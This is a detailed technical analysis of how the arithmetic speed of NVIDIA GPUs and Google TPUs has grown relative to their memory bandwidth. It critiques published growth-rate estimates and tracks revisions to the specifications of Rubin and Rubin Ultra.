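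The growth in machine balance is close to the 1.9-fold growth that Gholami and colleagues reported, even though the MIT data contain no CPUs. But about half of the growth happened in 2016 and 2017, when NVIDIA added 16-bit arithmetic and then tensor cores. Before and after those two years, the machine balance of NVIDIA's best GPUs grew about as slowly as in Epoch's estimate.

### The dataset and the choice of unit

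The dataset covers 102 datacenter GPUs that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025, from the C870 to the B300. It includes 82 named models, and the remaining entries are variants with, for example, a different memory size. Fifty-five of the GPUs use GDDR memory and 47 use HBM. The researchers left out gaming cards and "superchips", which combine a GPU with a CPU. They took the specifications from NVIDIA's documents where possible and otherwise from online hardware databases. NVIDIA has published less detail about its recent generations, so the researchers derived the figures for the B200 and B300 from those of multi-GPU server boards.

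The fastest unit changes at different times for different formats:

| Arithmetic | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | FP32 speed on general units until 2016, then FP16 speed on general units | Tensor cores from the V100 (2017) |
| 32-bit | General units | Tensor cores from the A100 (2020) |
| 64-bit | General units | Tensor cores from the A100 (2020) |

NVIDIA's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware until the P100 in 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 speeds in place of FP16 speeds for older chips. The tensor core speeds in the 32-bit row are for TF32, which they count as the same format as FP32. They leave out 8-bit and 4-bit formats because tensor cores usually speed up in proportion as the numbers get shorter. They also reject Huang's law, a much faster rate named after NVIDIA's chief executive, partly because it mixes formats.

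They fit a log-linear trend to each quantity, and also fit one directly to machine balance.

They do all of this twice, once for the whole dataset and once for the best GPU of each year. To choose the best GPU, they average each GPU's 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit peaks and take the one with the highest average among those with a known release price. Tensor cores are much faster at 16 bits, so the 16-bit peak dominates this average on recent chips. This method selects 18 GPUs.

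### Growth rates

| NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | All 102, per two years | Per year | Best of each year, per two years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 2.6 | 62.3% | 2.8 | 68.7% |
| 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.3 | 51.4% | 2.5 | 57.8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 | 22.6% | 1.7 | 29.6% |
| 16-bit machine balance | 1.8 | 32.5% | 1.7 | 30.2% |
| 32-bit machine balance | 1.5 | 23.5% | 1.5 | 21.8% |
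| 16-bit machine balance, sparse | 2.0 | 40.8% | – | – |

The direct fits to machine balance agree with the separate fits to speed and bandwidth. For the best GPUs, dividing the growth factor for speed by the one for bandwidth gives 1.687 ÷ 1.296 = 1.302, which matches the 30.2% growth in the table.

The sparse rate is higher only because NVIDIA introduced sparsity with the A100, so the doubling affects just the later part of the line and doesn't show how fast the hardware improved between 2007 and 2020.

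Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate 90% confidence intervals for all of their rates. Their appendix gives sample sizes and R² values (the share of variation the trend line explains), which are enough to approximate these intervals. For the 16-bit balance, the intervals are roughly 30% to 35% growth a year for all GPUs and 26% to 34% for the best ones. The interval for all GPUs is probably too narrow, because variants of one chip are not independent evidence about the trend.

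A small interval also doesn't mean that growth was steady. The trend for the best GPUs' 16-bit balance has an R² of 0.94, but data that rise in one big step can give nearly as high an R² as data that rise evenly.

### Why the best GPUs have slower growth in machine balance

Restricting the sample to the best GPUs raises the yearly growth factor for 16-bit speed from 1.623 to 1.687 (3.9%) and for bandwidth from 1.226 to 1.296 (5.7%). Machine balance, the ratio of speed to bandwidth, grew slightly more slowly among these GPUs because the restriction raises the bandwidth factor more.

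The cause is the cheaper cards in the full dataset. NVIDIA gave them tensor cores but often kept GDDR, while its best GPUs have all used HBM since the P100. Cards with high arithmetic throughput relative to their bandwidth therefore appear mostly in the later years and make the trend steeper. The best GPUs average 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth, while the full dataset averages 1.2 TB/s. The highest 16-bit balance in the full dataset is about 490 FLOP per byte, compared with 300 among the best GPUs.

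The difference between 32.5% and 30.2% is well within the margins of error, though. The choice between these two samples has little effect on the estimated growth of machine balance, but it matters a good deal for bandwidth alone.

### The disagreement with Epoch AI

For 16-bit arithmetic, the MIT estimate is 62% a year and Rahman's estimate for Epoch AI is 36%. Over ten years, those rates compound to increases of 127-fold and 22-fold, respectively. For 32-bit arithmetic, Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their 51% rate with a 28% rate they attribute to Epoch, although Epoch's 2023 study gave 35%.

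Del Sozzo and colleagues offer two explanations. Epoch's data cover many kinds of hardware from many makers, which gives rarely used devices as much weight as the GPUs that do most AI work. Epoch also separates general units from tensor cores, while Del Sozzo and colleagues pool the two.

Chip selection can change a growth rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite Baily and colleagues, who found that speed grew by only 23% a year in a database that mixes laptop, desktop and datacenter GPUs. But Baily and colleagues also used only general units, so their result can't separate the effect of chip selection from the effect of the type of arithmetic unit.

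Looking only at NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs does not bring Epoch AI's tensor-core trend any closer to the MIT rate of 62% a year. Epoch's table of peak speeds has 32 tensor-core entries for these GPUs, excluding gaming cards and superchips. A log-linear fit to them gives growth of about 33% a year, the same as the fit to all 59 entries from all makers. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 19% to 48%, but even its upper end is well below the MIT rate.

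Taking only the best GPU of each year makes a difference. From 2017 to 2025, these GPUs went from 125 to about 2,250 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. A fit through the nine yearly values gives growth of about 53% a year, much faster than Epoch's 36% but slower than the 68.7% that Del Sozzo and colleagues get for the best GPUs since 2007.

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from pooling. Del Sozzo and colleagues defend pooling by arguing that general units and tensor cores compete for space on the chip. NVIDIA gave the B300 far fewer 64-bit general units than the H100, which left more room for tensor cores. A trend for general units alone would show a decline, even though the B300 is a much better chip for AI.

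This is a good argument against relying on general units but a weaker one for pooling, because a trend for tensor cores alone also captures this kind of trade. If NVIDIA removes general units and uses the space to make its tensor cores faster, the tensor-core peak goes up. Only a pooled trend includes the arrival of tensor cores, which happened once.

Del Sozzo and colleagues don't expect their growth rates to continue either. They say many of the gains came from short-term solutions that may soon yield less, such as smaller number formats and packages with more than one die.

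They also criticise Epoch AI for not tracking how arithmetic speed grows relative to memory bandwidth. This is only partly fair, because Epoch published growth rates for both in 2023 and pointed out that bandwidth was growing more slowly, though it did not fit a trend to the ratio.

### How much the change of unit adds

Machine balance shows the effect of pooling most clearly. The table below covers NVIDIA's best GPUs from the start of the MIT series to its end. The P100 has two rows because the series switches from FP32 to FP16 there.

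| GPU | Peak used | TFLOP/s | Bandwidth, TB/s | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C870 (2007) | FP32, general units | 0.35 | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| P100 (2016) | FP32, general units | 10.6 | 0.73 | 14 |
| P100 (2016) | FP16, general units | 21.2 | 0.73 | 29 |
| V100 (2017) | FP16, tensor cores | 125 | 0.90 | 139 |
| B300 (2025) | FP16, tensor cores | 2,250 | 7.7 | 292 |

Machine balance rose 65-fold in total. It grew 3.2-fold in FP32 over the nine years from the C870 to the P100. Switching to FP16 on the P100 doubled it. Moving to the V100's tensor cores multiplied it by another 4.8, and it has grown only 2.1-fold in the eight years since.

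The two switches together account for a 9.6-fold increase, more than half of the total on a logarithmic scale. Without them, machine balance grew 6.8-fold over 17 years, or 1.3-fold every two years (12% a year), close to the 14% a year that Epoch's rates imply.

The exact growth rate depends on which chips are used as endpoints. For the tensor-core period, growth from the V100 to the B300 is 10% a year, while a fit through the best GPU of each year gives about 14%. Both rates are less than half the published 30.2%.

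A straight-line fit also exaggerates the effect of the switches. Machine balance grew by an average of 26% a year from the C870 to the B300, but the fitted rate is 30.2%. When data points are evenly spaced, a sudden jump halfway through the period raises the fitted slope 1.5 times as much as the same gain spread evenly, because the jump puts most of the early points below the line and most of the late points above it. NVIDIA's two switches came almost exactly in the middle of the MIT series, where they affect the slope most.

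Del Sozzo and colleagues answer part of this objection by arguing that using FP32 speeds for older chips does not bias the trend, because those chips had to run 16-bit work on 32-bit units. They are right about what the chips could do, but the doubling in 2016 still came from a change of format, and the fitted line includes it in a constant growth rate.

The 32-bit data follow the same pattern. On general units, the ratio of 32-bit speed to bandwidth levelled off before 2020, partly because HBM gave the new GPUs much more bandwidth. The ratio started to rise again when the A100's tensor cores became the fastest unit. The 23.5% annual growth in 32-bit balance therefore averages a period of little growth and a large jump.

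### 64-bit arithmetic as a control

Sixty-four-bit arithmetic gives a useful comparison because its number format never changed. On the H100, tensor cores do 64-bit arithmetic only twice as fast as the general units, whereas 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is almost fifteen times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic on the general units.

Among the best GPUs, 64-bit speed grew 2.0-fold every two years (41.2% a year), while its ratio to bandwidth grew 1.15-fold (7.3% a year). These figures cover 12 GPUs, because Del Sozzo and colleagues exclude chips with eight or fewer general-purpose 64-bit units per streaming multiprocessor. The ratio doesn't follow a straight line closely (R² = 0.38), which implies a 90% interval of roughly 2% to 13% a year for its growth.

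Even the top of this range is below the 17% a year implied by Ma and Patterson's 64-bit figures for 2012 to 2022. The end year explains most of the difference. Ma and Patterson stop in the year of the H100, when NVIDIA's 64-bit speed was at its peak, and the MIT series goes on to the B200:

| GPU | 64-bit TFLOP/s | Bandwidth, TB/s | FLOP per byte | Growth since the C2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2070 (2011) | 0.52 | 0.14 | 3.6 | – |
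| H100 (2022) | 67 | 3.35 | 20 | 17% a year |
| B200 (2024) | about 40 | 7.7 | about 5 | about 3% a year |

If the MIT series had ended with the H100, it would have given the same 17% a year as Ma and Patterson. A good part of that growth comes from the H100's 64-bit tensor cores. With general units alone, the H100's balance is 10 FLOP per byte, a rise of 10% a year since the C2070.

After the H100, NVIDIA cut 64-bit speed while more than doubling bandwidth, so the ratio of 64-bit speed to bandwidth fell by about three quarters in two years. The B300 would lower the trend further, but it has too few 64-bit units to qualify for the series. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, AMD's best GPU of 2025, the MI355X, is 63 times faster than the B300 in 64-bit arithmetic.

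This decline makes 64-bit arithmetic an imperfect control, since NVIDIA was giving the space to other units. Still, the 16-bit and 64-bit trends for the best GPUs come from chips with the same memory, and the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth grew by 30.2% a year for 16-bit and 7.3% for 64-bit. The difference comes mainly from NVIDIA's decision to devote chip area to low-precision matrix arithmetic, and slow memory alone can't explain it. On the datacenter cards with few 64-bit units, which NVIDIA mostly derives from its gaming and workstation designs, 64-bit speed grew by 20% a year and its ratio to bandwidth did not grow.

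## NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs, generation by generation

The MIT series ends with the B300. By October 2026, NVIDIA was shipping the next generation, Rubin, which has far more memory bandwidth but only moderately faster 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit machine balance of NVIDIA's GPUs rose tenfold from the P100 in 2016 to the H100 in 2022, stayed near 300 FLOP per byte in the following generation, and then fell to about 208 with Rubin.

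Growth rates for these GPUs therefore depend heavily on the years chosen. Machine balance grew by 47% a year from the P100 to the H100, then fell by 8% a year through Rubin.

### The figures for each GPU

The table covers the main datacenter version of each GPU and uses NVIDIA's specifications. For the H100, H200, B200 and B300, NVIDIA lists sparse 16-bit peaks, so the table shows half the listed values.

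| GPU | Launch | Dense 16-bit TFLOP/s | Bandwidth, TB/s | FLOP per byte | Bytes per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 0.73 | 29 | 0.035 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 0.90 | 139 | 0.0072 |
| A100 40 GB | 2020 | 312 | 1.56 | 201 | 0.0050 |
| A100 80 GB | 2020 | 312 | 2.04 | 153 | 0.0065 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 0.0034 |
| H200 | 2023 | 989 | 4.8 | 206 | 0.0049 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 | 0.0036 |
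| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 | 0.0036 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 | 0.0048 |

NVIDIA labels the 16-bit peak on its Rubin product page as dense, but the 1,979 TFLOP/s it lists for the H100 is sparse. Comparing the two figures directly would make 16-bit speed appear to have only doubled in four years, when it quadrupled.

The page also gives totals for larger systems, which differ slightly from the per-GPU figures because of rounding, but not enough to affect any conclusion here. For example, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 1,400 TB/s of memory bandwidth, or 19.4 TB/s per GPU.

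The entries for the B200 and B300, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, are less certain. With the bandwidth of 7.7 TB/s that Del Sozzo and colleagues use, the balance would be 292 instead of 281.

Blackwell also comes in a faster version, the GB200, which combines two GPUs with an NVIDIA CPU. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) puts Rubin's 16-bit speed at about 1.6 times that of the GB200, which implies about 2,500 TFLOP/s for each GPU in a GB200. With 8 TB/s of bandwidth, each GPU has a balance of about 312, slightly above the H100's.

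The H100 therefore has the highest balance in the table, but the Blackwell version used in the GB200 has a higher one. According to Chu and colleagues, most Blackwell GPUs went into rack-scale systems like those built around the GB200, so it is safer to say that 16-bit balance levelled off at roughly 280 to 310 between 2022 and 2025.

### What changed at each step

NVIDIA introduced tensor cores with the V100 and has since raised 16-bit speed mainly by making them wider, so that each streaming multiprocessor (a "block" in the table below) completes more multiply-adds per cycle. The last column is twice the product of the other three.

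| GPU | Blocks | 16-bit multiply-adds per block per cycle | Clock, GHz | TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 56 | 128 | 1.48 | 21 |
| V100 | 80 | 512 | 1.53 | 125 |
| A100 | 108 | 1,024 | 1.41 | 312 |
| H100 | 132 | 2,048 | 1.83 | 989 |
| GB200, per GPU | 160 | 4,096 | 1.90 | 2,490 |
| Rubin | 224 | 4,096 | 2.38 | 4,370 |

From the V100 to the GB200, 16-bit speed grew 20-fold. Wider tensor cores contributed a factor of 8, more blocks a factor of 2, and a faster clock a factor of 1.24. Over the same period, memory bandwidth grew 8.9-fold.

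Rubin broke this pattern. Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA doubled the width of the tensor cores again, but only for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, because it expects most AI work to move to those formats. 16-bit speed grew only through more blocks and a faster clock. Rubin has 60% more transistors than Blackwell and is about 60% faster in 16-bit arithmetic, so 16-bit speed per transistor did not improve. Its 8-bit and 4-bit speeds rose about 3.5-fold, more than its bandwidth did, so machine balance fell only for larger formats.

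Rubin's hardware figures multiply out to 4,370 TFLOP/s, 9% more than the 4,000 NVIDIA states. The chip may run 16-bit work at a lower clock speed, as the PCIe version of the H100 does for tensor core work. The higher figure would give a balance of 227, still well below Blackwell's.

Memory bandwidth has improved within generations as well as between them. The 80 GB A100 came out about half a year after the 40 GB version, with the same peak arithmetic speed and 31% more bandwidth. The H200 likewise kept the H100's peak speed and increased its bandwidth, so both upgrades lowered machine balance.

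Because of these upgrades, comparisons between generations depend on which version of each GPU they use. Among the first versions, balance rose from 139 on the V100 to 201 on the A100 and 295 on the H100, growing by almost half each time. It then slipped to 281 on the B200 and fell to 208 on Rubin. Comparing the upgraded 80 GB A100 with the first version of the H100 instead makes balance appear to nearly double in two years.

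Bandwidth grew 2.4-fold from the B200 to Rubin, the largest increase between neighbouring rows of the first table. HBM4, the new memory generation, doubles the width of the connection, and NVIDIA also pushed for faster pins, according to Chu and colleagues to catch up with the bandwidth of AMD's competing MI450. Machine balance therefore depends partly on commercial choices, and it can fall when a competitor offers more bandwidth.

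NVIDIA has also designed the Rubin CPX, a chip with the opposite priorities. It is meant for the prompt-reading stage of running a language model, which needs a lot of arithmetic but little bandwidth. According to *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025), the CPX has about 60% of the ordinary Rubin's 4-bit speed but, at 2 TB/s, only a tenth of its bandwidth. Its ratio of 4-bit speed to bandwidth is therefore about six times as high.

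The CPX saves money by using GDDR7 instead of HBM, which Patel and colleagues describe as the most expensive component of a GB300 package. But Chu and colleagues report that by February 2026 NVIDIA was exploring versions with HBM, partly because rising prices for conventional DRAM had reduced the savings. A trend that includes chips like the CPX would show a much larger gap between arithmetic and bandwidth than one based only on general-purpose datacenter GPUs.

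In 32-bit arithmetic on the general units, Rubin continues the decline in balance that began after the H100. NVIDIA lists a peak of 130 TFLOP/s, or about 7 FLOP per byte, down from 10 on the B200. Rubin's 64-bit peak of 33 TFLOP/s roughly matches that of the H100's general units, although Rubin has almost six times the bandwidth.

### Growth over different periods

The next table shows the constant growth rate between pairs of chips, as a factor per two years with the annual rate in brackets.

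| Period | 16-bit FLOP/s | Bandwidth | Machine balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to H100, 2016–2022 | 3.6 (90%) | 1.7 (29%) | 2.17 (47%) |
| P100 to Rubin, 2016–2026 | 2.9 (69%) | 1.9 (39%) | 1.48 (22%) |
| V100 to H100, 2017–2022 | 2.3 (51%) | 1.7 (30%) | 1.35 (16%) |
| V100 to Rubin, 2017–2026 | 2.2 (47%) | 2.0 (40%) | 1.09 (5%) |
| A100 40 GB to B200, 2020–2025 | 2.2 (48%) | 1.9 (39%) | 1.14 (7%) |
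| A100 80 GB to B200, 2020–2025 | 2.2 (48%) | 1.7 (31%) | 1.28 (13%) |
| H100 to Rubin, 2022–2026 | 2.0 (42%) | 2.4 (55%) | 0.84 (−8%) |

The choice of starting chip matters most around the arrival of tensor cores. Starting with the V100 instead of the P100, which came out only a year earlier, cuts the growth in balance up to Rubin from 22% a year to 5%. The first row shows even faster growth than the 1.9-fold every two years that Gholami and colleagues reported, because it covers only the six years up to the H100, which include the jump to tensor cores.

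The V100 and Rubin make the fairest long-term comparison for 16-bit tensor cores because they are nine years apart and both are the first versions of their generations. Peak FLOP/s grew 32-fold and memory bandwidth 21-fold, so machine balance (the ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth) rose by only about 50%.

The last row shows bandwidth growing faster than arithmetic speed, but it starts at the H100, whose machine balance was unusually high. From the H200, a year later, to Rubin, arithmetic speed and bandwidth both grew about fourfold in three years, or 2.5-fold every two years, so machine balance barely changed. There is good evidence that the 16-bit gap has not grown since 2022, but weaker evidence that it has begun a lasting decline.

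Using the 40 GB A100 instead of the 80 GB version doesn't affect the growth in peak FLOP/s, but it lowers the starting bandwidth by about a quarter. Bandwidth then appears to grow by 39% a year instead of 31%, and machine balance by 7% instead of 13%. NVIDIA sold both versions as the A100, so an estimate of balance growth can be off by almost a factor of two if the dataset doesn't specify the memory size.

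The rows ending with the B200 use 2025, the year Prasanna assigned to it. Using its launch year, 2024, instead raises annual growth since the 80 GB A100 to 64% for speed and 41% for bandwidth. Annual growth in balance rises less, from 13% to 16%.

A log-linear fit depends less on any single pair of GPUs. Fitting machine balance against launch year for the eight GPUs with tensor cores in the first table gives growth of about 7% a year, or 1.14-fold every two years, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0% to 14% a year. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the sample is small and several entries are variants of the same chip. Without Rubin, the fitted rate would be about 10% a year.

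### How Rubin's stated bandwidth changed

NVIDIA changed Rubin's bandwidth figure three times between first announcing the chip and starting to ship it. The number of memory stacks stayed at eight, and only the planned speed of each pin changed. The table below uses the final 16-bit speed of 4,000 TFLOP/s throughout to isolate the effect of these changes.

| Date of figure | Bandwidth, TB/s | Gbit/s per pin | FLOP per byte | Bandwidth growth since the H100, per two years |
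|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 | 6.4 | 308 | 2.0 (40% a year) |
| September 2025 | 20.5 | 10 | 195 | 2.5 (57%) |
| January 2026 | 22 | 10.8 | 182 | 2.6 (60%) |
| October 2026 | 19.2 | 9.4 | 208 | 2.4 (55%) |

NVIDIA first announced 13 TB/s of HBM4 bandwidth for Vera Rubin. Patel and colleagues reported an increase to 20.5 TB/s in September 2025, and NVIDIA raised the figure to about 22 TB/s at CES in January 2026. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* attributes this increase, too, to competition from AMD.

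That target required memory pins to run well above the speed in the HBM4 industry standard. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues reported that memory makers were struggling to reach it and said they expected the first GPUs to ship with closer to 20 TB/s. The final figure was slightly below that.

The cut appeared between NVIDIA's June and October documents, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026). *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that NVIDIA at first edited the specification sheet quietly. NVIDIA later said that the earlier figures were preliminary targets, that the new ones describe what the system sustains in volume production, and that independent benchmarks had already used the production specifications (TecStudio, *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin*, 2026).

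Rubin now has two memory bandwidth figures, depending on the system. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) reports that NVIDIA cut the total bandwidth of the HGX Rubin NVL8, a server board with eight GPUs, from 176 to 130 TB/s. That is 16.25 TB/s per GPU, 15% less than in the 72-GPU rack. The board's memory capacity also fell, from 2.3 to 2 TB. The 15% gap and the lower capacity would both roughly fit GPUs with seven working memory stacks instead of eight, but this is a guess.

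If the GPUs on this board keep the 16-bit speed of 4,000 TFLOP/s, their balance is 246. TecStudio reports small cuts to the board's 8-bit and 4-bit training speeds, but ServerNews reports that AI performance is unchanged, so the board's arithmetic speed is less certain than the rack's.

Comparing similar systems shows more clearly how much Rubin changed. On eight-GPU boards, balance fell from 281 with the B200 to 246 with Rubin (about 12%). In rack systems, it fell from 312 with the GB200 to 208 with Rubin (33%). Even using the eight-GPU board's lower bandwidth, memory bandwidth has grown 2.2-fold every two years (48% a year) since the H100, slightly faster than 16-bit speed.

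These revisions are large enough to change the conclusion drawn from a dataset of announced figures. If a researcher recorded Rubin's bandwidth as 13 TB/s in spring 2025 and later added the final arithmetic speed, Rubin's balance would come out slightly higher than the H100's. With any of the later bandwidth figures, it comes out much lower.

The effect on a fitted trend is smaller but still noticeable. In the fit to eight GPUs above, machine balance grows by 9.5% a year with Rubin's memory bandwidth at 13 TB/s, 6.9% with the final figure and 6.0% with 22 TB/s. The newest chip in a dataset is the most likely to have preliminary specifications, and its position at the end of the line gives it a strong influence on the slope.

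Preliminary figures can be too high or, like the H100's early bandwidth figure, too low. Recording the date of each specification and replacing preliminary figures with final ones once a chip ships would avoid most of these errors.

### Rubin Ultra

NVIDIA's next planned GPU, Rubin Ultra, could widen the 16-bit gap again, but its memory is still undecided. As first announced, it would have four large processor dies, up to 1 TB of HBM and a 4-bit speed of 100 PFLOP/s (100,000 TFLOP/s), according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra With Next-Gen Vera CPUs*. That is twice the headline figure for the ordinary Rubin. NVIDIA planned to use 16 stacks of HBM4E, an improved version of HBM4.

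In August 2026, The Information reported that NVIDIA was testing versions of Rubin Ultra with only 192 or 256 GB of memory because it might not be able to buy enough HBM. Both capacities are below the ordinary Rubin's 288 GB. Some versions had fewer than 16 HBM stacks, and some used HBM4 instead of HBM4E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. According to 권 (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, NVIDIA had tested at least three samples but had not fixed the final specification.

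A further report in September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026), said that NVIDIA was moving from stacks of twelve DRAM dies to stacks of eight. NVIDIA has not confirmed any of these changes.

Reducing a GPU's memory capacity doesn't necessarily reduce its bandwidth, because the height of a memory stack mainly determines its capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which also published the two analyses by Chu, Patel and their colleagues, makes this argument in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达Rubin Ultra缩水*. Cutting each stack from twelve dies to eight would use a third less DRAM, and bandwidth could stay the same or even rise if the number of stacks and their connections did not change.

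Removing stacks would be more serious. Suppose Rubin Ultra has twice Rubin's 16-bit speed, or 8,000 TFLOP/s, and each stack provides 2.4 TB/s, as on Rubin. These are assumptions for illustration, not NVIDIA's figures:

| HBM stacks | Bandwidth, TB/s | 16-bit FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38.4 | 208 |
| 12 | 28.8 | 278 |
| 8 | 19.2 | 417 |

Machine balance would stay at Rubin's level with all 16 stacks but exceed the H100's 295 FLOP per byte with 11 or fewer. HBM4E's faster pins could offset some of the bandwidth lost from having fewer stacks, but not if NVIDIA returned to HBM4.

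The reported 192 GB version might have only eight stacks. Rubin's stacks hold 36 GB in twelve dies, or 3 GB per die, so a stack of eight such dies would hold 24 GB, and eight stacks would hold 192 GB. But NVIDIA could also use fewer processor dies in this version, which would lower its arithmetic speed and keep its machine balance closer to Rubin's.

Rubin Ultra's release date is also uncertain. NVIDIA plans to launch it in the second half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis reported that the rack designed for it had been delayed to 2028. According to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026), NVIDIA said its roadmap was intact, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not address the reported delay.

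## Google's TPUs and other makers' accelerators

Google's TPUs are a good test of whether the gap is specific to NVIDIA. Every large TPU since 2017 has had tensor cores (which Google calls matrix multiply units) that work in BF16, so the number format and type of arithmetic unit stay the same throughout the series. From 2017 to 2025, BF16 speed grew 2.7-fold every two years (63% a year), memory bandwidth 1.8-fold (34%) and machine balance 1.5-fold (22%). NVIDIA's 16-bit machine balance grew by only 9% a year over the same period, from the V100 to the B300.

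The balance of AMD's chips has also risen. In 2025, the newest chips from Google, AMD and NVIDIA all had a 16-bit balance of around 300 FLOP per byte. Amazon's and Huawei's chips have not followed the same trend.

### The TPU series

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the figures for the five large training chips, from v2 to Ironwood. Ironwood's bandwidth is from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. The peak speeds of the lower-cost v5e and v6e are also from Google Cloud, and the v5e's bandwidth is from StorageReview's *Google Ironwood TPU a massive leap in AI inference performance*.

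| TPU | Year | BF16 TFLOP/s | 8-bit peak, trillion per second | Bandwidth, TB/s | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 2015 | – | 92 (INT8) | 0.034 | 2,700 (INT8) |
| v2 | 2017 | 46 | – | 0.70 | 66 |
| v3 | 2018 | 123 | – | 0.90 | 137 |
| v4 | 2021 | 275 | 275 (INT8) | 1.20 | 229 |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 | 918 (INT8) | 2.77 | 166 |
| Ironwood (v7) | 2025 | 2,307 | 4,614 (FP8) | 7.38 | 313 |
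| *v5e, lower-cost* | 2023 | 197 | 393 (INT8) | 0.8 | 246 |
| *v6e, lower-cost* | 2024 | 918 | 1,836 (INT8) | 1.64 | 560 |

Jouppi and colleagues give Ironwood's bandwidth as 7.3 TB/s, which would raise its balance only from 313 to 316. Google's programming framework JAX presents each Ironwood chip as two devices, each with its own half of the memory, so dividing the whole chip's peak FLOP/s by one device's bandwidth would wrongly double the balance. *Fuse-All MoE Inference Kernel with Load Balancing on TPUs* (2026) uses whole-chip figures for both and gets 313 in BF16 and 625 in FP8.

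### The arrival of HBM

Google built TPU v1 only to run trained neural networks. It could do 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but its DDR3 memory supplied only 34 GB/s. To reach that speed, a program had to do about 2,700 operations on every byte it fetched from memory. A layer that uses each one-byte weight in a single multiply-add per input needs a batch of about 1,350 inputs to do this. Simple networks made up of such layers accounted for 61% of Google's neural network workload in 2016.

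TPU v2 used HBM instead, which increased bandwidth about 21-fold, from 34 GB/s to 700 GB/s. (Jouppi and colleagues put the increase at 30-fold, which doesn't match these figures.) Peak speed halved because Google switched from 8-bit integers to BF16, which needs larger multipliers, and fitted half as many of them. The balance fell from 2,700 to 66 operations per byte.

Part of this fall comes from the change of format, since a BF16 value takes two bytes. FLOP per value, which corrects for this, fell by a factor of 21, from 2,700 to 131. Bandwidth rose by the same factor.

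The growth rates below exclude v1 because a trend line starting there would show the balance of TPUs falling steeply over the decade, even though it has risen almost fivefold since v2.

### Growth of the large training chips

| Large TPUs, BF16 | FLOP/s, per two years | Bandwidth | Machine balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 to Ironwood, 2017–2025 | 2.7 (63% a year) | 1.8 (34%) | 1.48 (22%) |
| v3 to Ironwood, 2018–2025 | 2.3 (52%) | 1.8 (35%) | 1.27 (13%) |
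| Log-linear fit to all five chips | 2.3 (53%) | 1.7 (32%) | 1.35 (16%) |

As with NVIDIA's GPUs, a single early chip strongly affects the result. From v2 to v3, Google doubled the number of tensor cores and raised the clock speed by a third, but bandwidth rose by only 29%, so the balance of peak FLOP/s to bandwidth doubled in a year. Starting the series at v3 instead of v2 lowers the growth in balance from 22% a year to 13%.

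The fit is a fairer summary, but five chips are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 37% a year.

The balance of the large TPUs didn't rise steadily, either. It fell from 229 on v4 to 166 on v5p, because Google went from four HBM stacks to six and used a faster generation of memory. V4 has a 128 MiB on-chip store that v3 lacks, and a high DRAM balance matters less when a program can keep its data on the chip. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, switched the store off to measure its effect, and found that it made Google's production workloads 1.2 times faster overall and doubled the speed of one network with small weights and small batches.

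That paper also dates v4 to 2020, when Google first deployed it, rather than 2021. Using 2020 lowers the fitted growth in balance only slightly, to 15% a year.

Unlike NVIDIA's chips, TPUs got faster partly through much higher clock rates. The published peak FLOP/s and array sizes imply that the clock rate rose by a factor of about 3, from 0.7 GHz on v2 to 2.2 GHz on Ironwood, and that the remaining factor of 16 came from more multipliers.

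Google's most prominent growth figure is higher than any in the table. Jouppi and colleagues report that peak speed per chip rose 100-fold over eight years, or 3.2-fold every two years, but this compares BF16 on TPU v2 with FP8 on Ironwood. They also note that the increase within BF16 is 50-fold. Bandwidth rose tenfold, so the ratio of peak speed to bandwidth rose tenfold by the first comparison and fivefold by the second.

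### Why the lower-cost chips need a separate trend

The v6e has a balance of 560 FLOP per byte, by far the highest of any HBM chip in these tables. It has twice the BF16 speed of the v5p but only 59% of its bandwidth and a third of its memory capacity. HBM is expensive, so chips meant to be cheap tend to have less of it.

In a single series of all the TPUs, the balance would more than triple from the v5p to the v6e and then fall by 44% with Ironwood a year later, though neither change happened within a product line. A trend ending in 2024 would be the most misleading. The balance grew 1.8-fold every two years (36% a year) from v2 to v6e, almost the rate Gholami and colleagues found, but much of that growth comes from switching to a cheaper type of chip.

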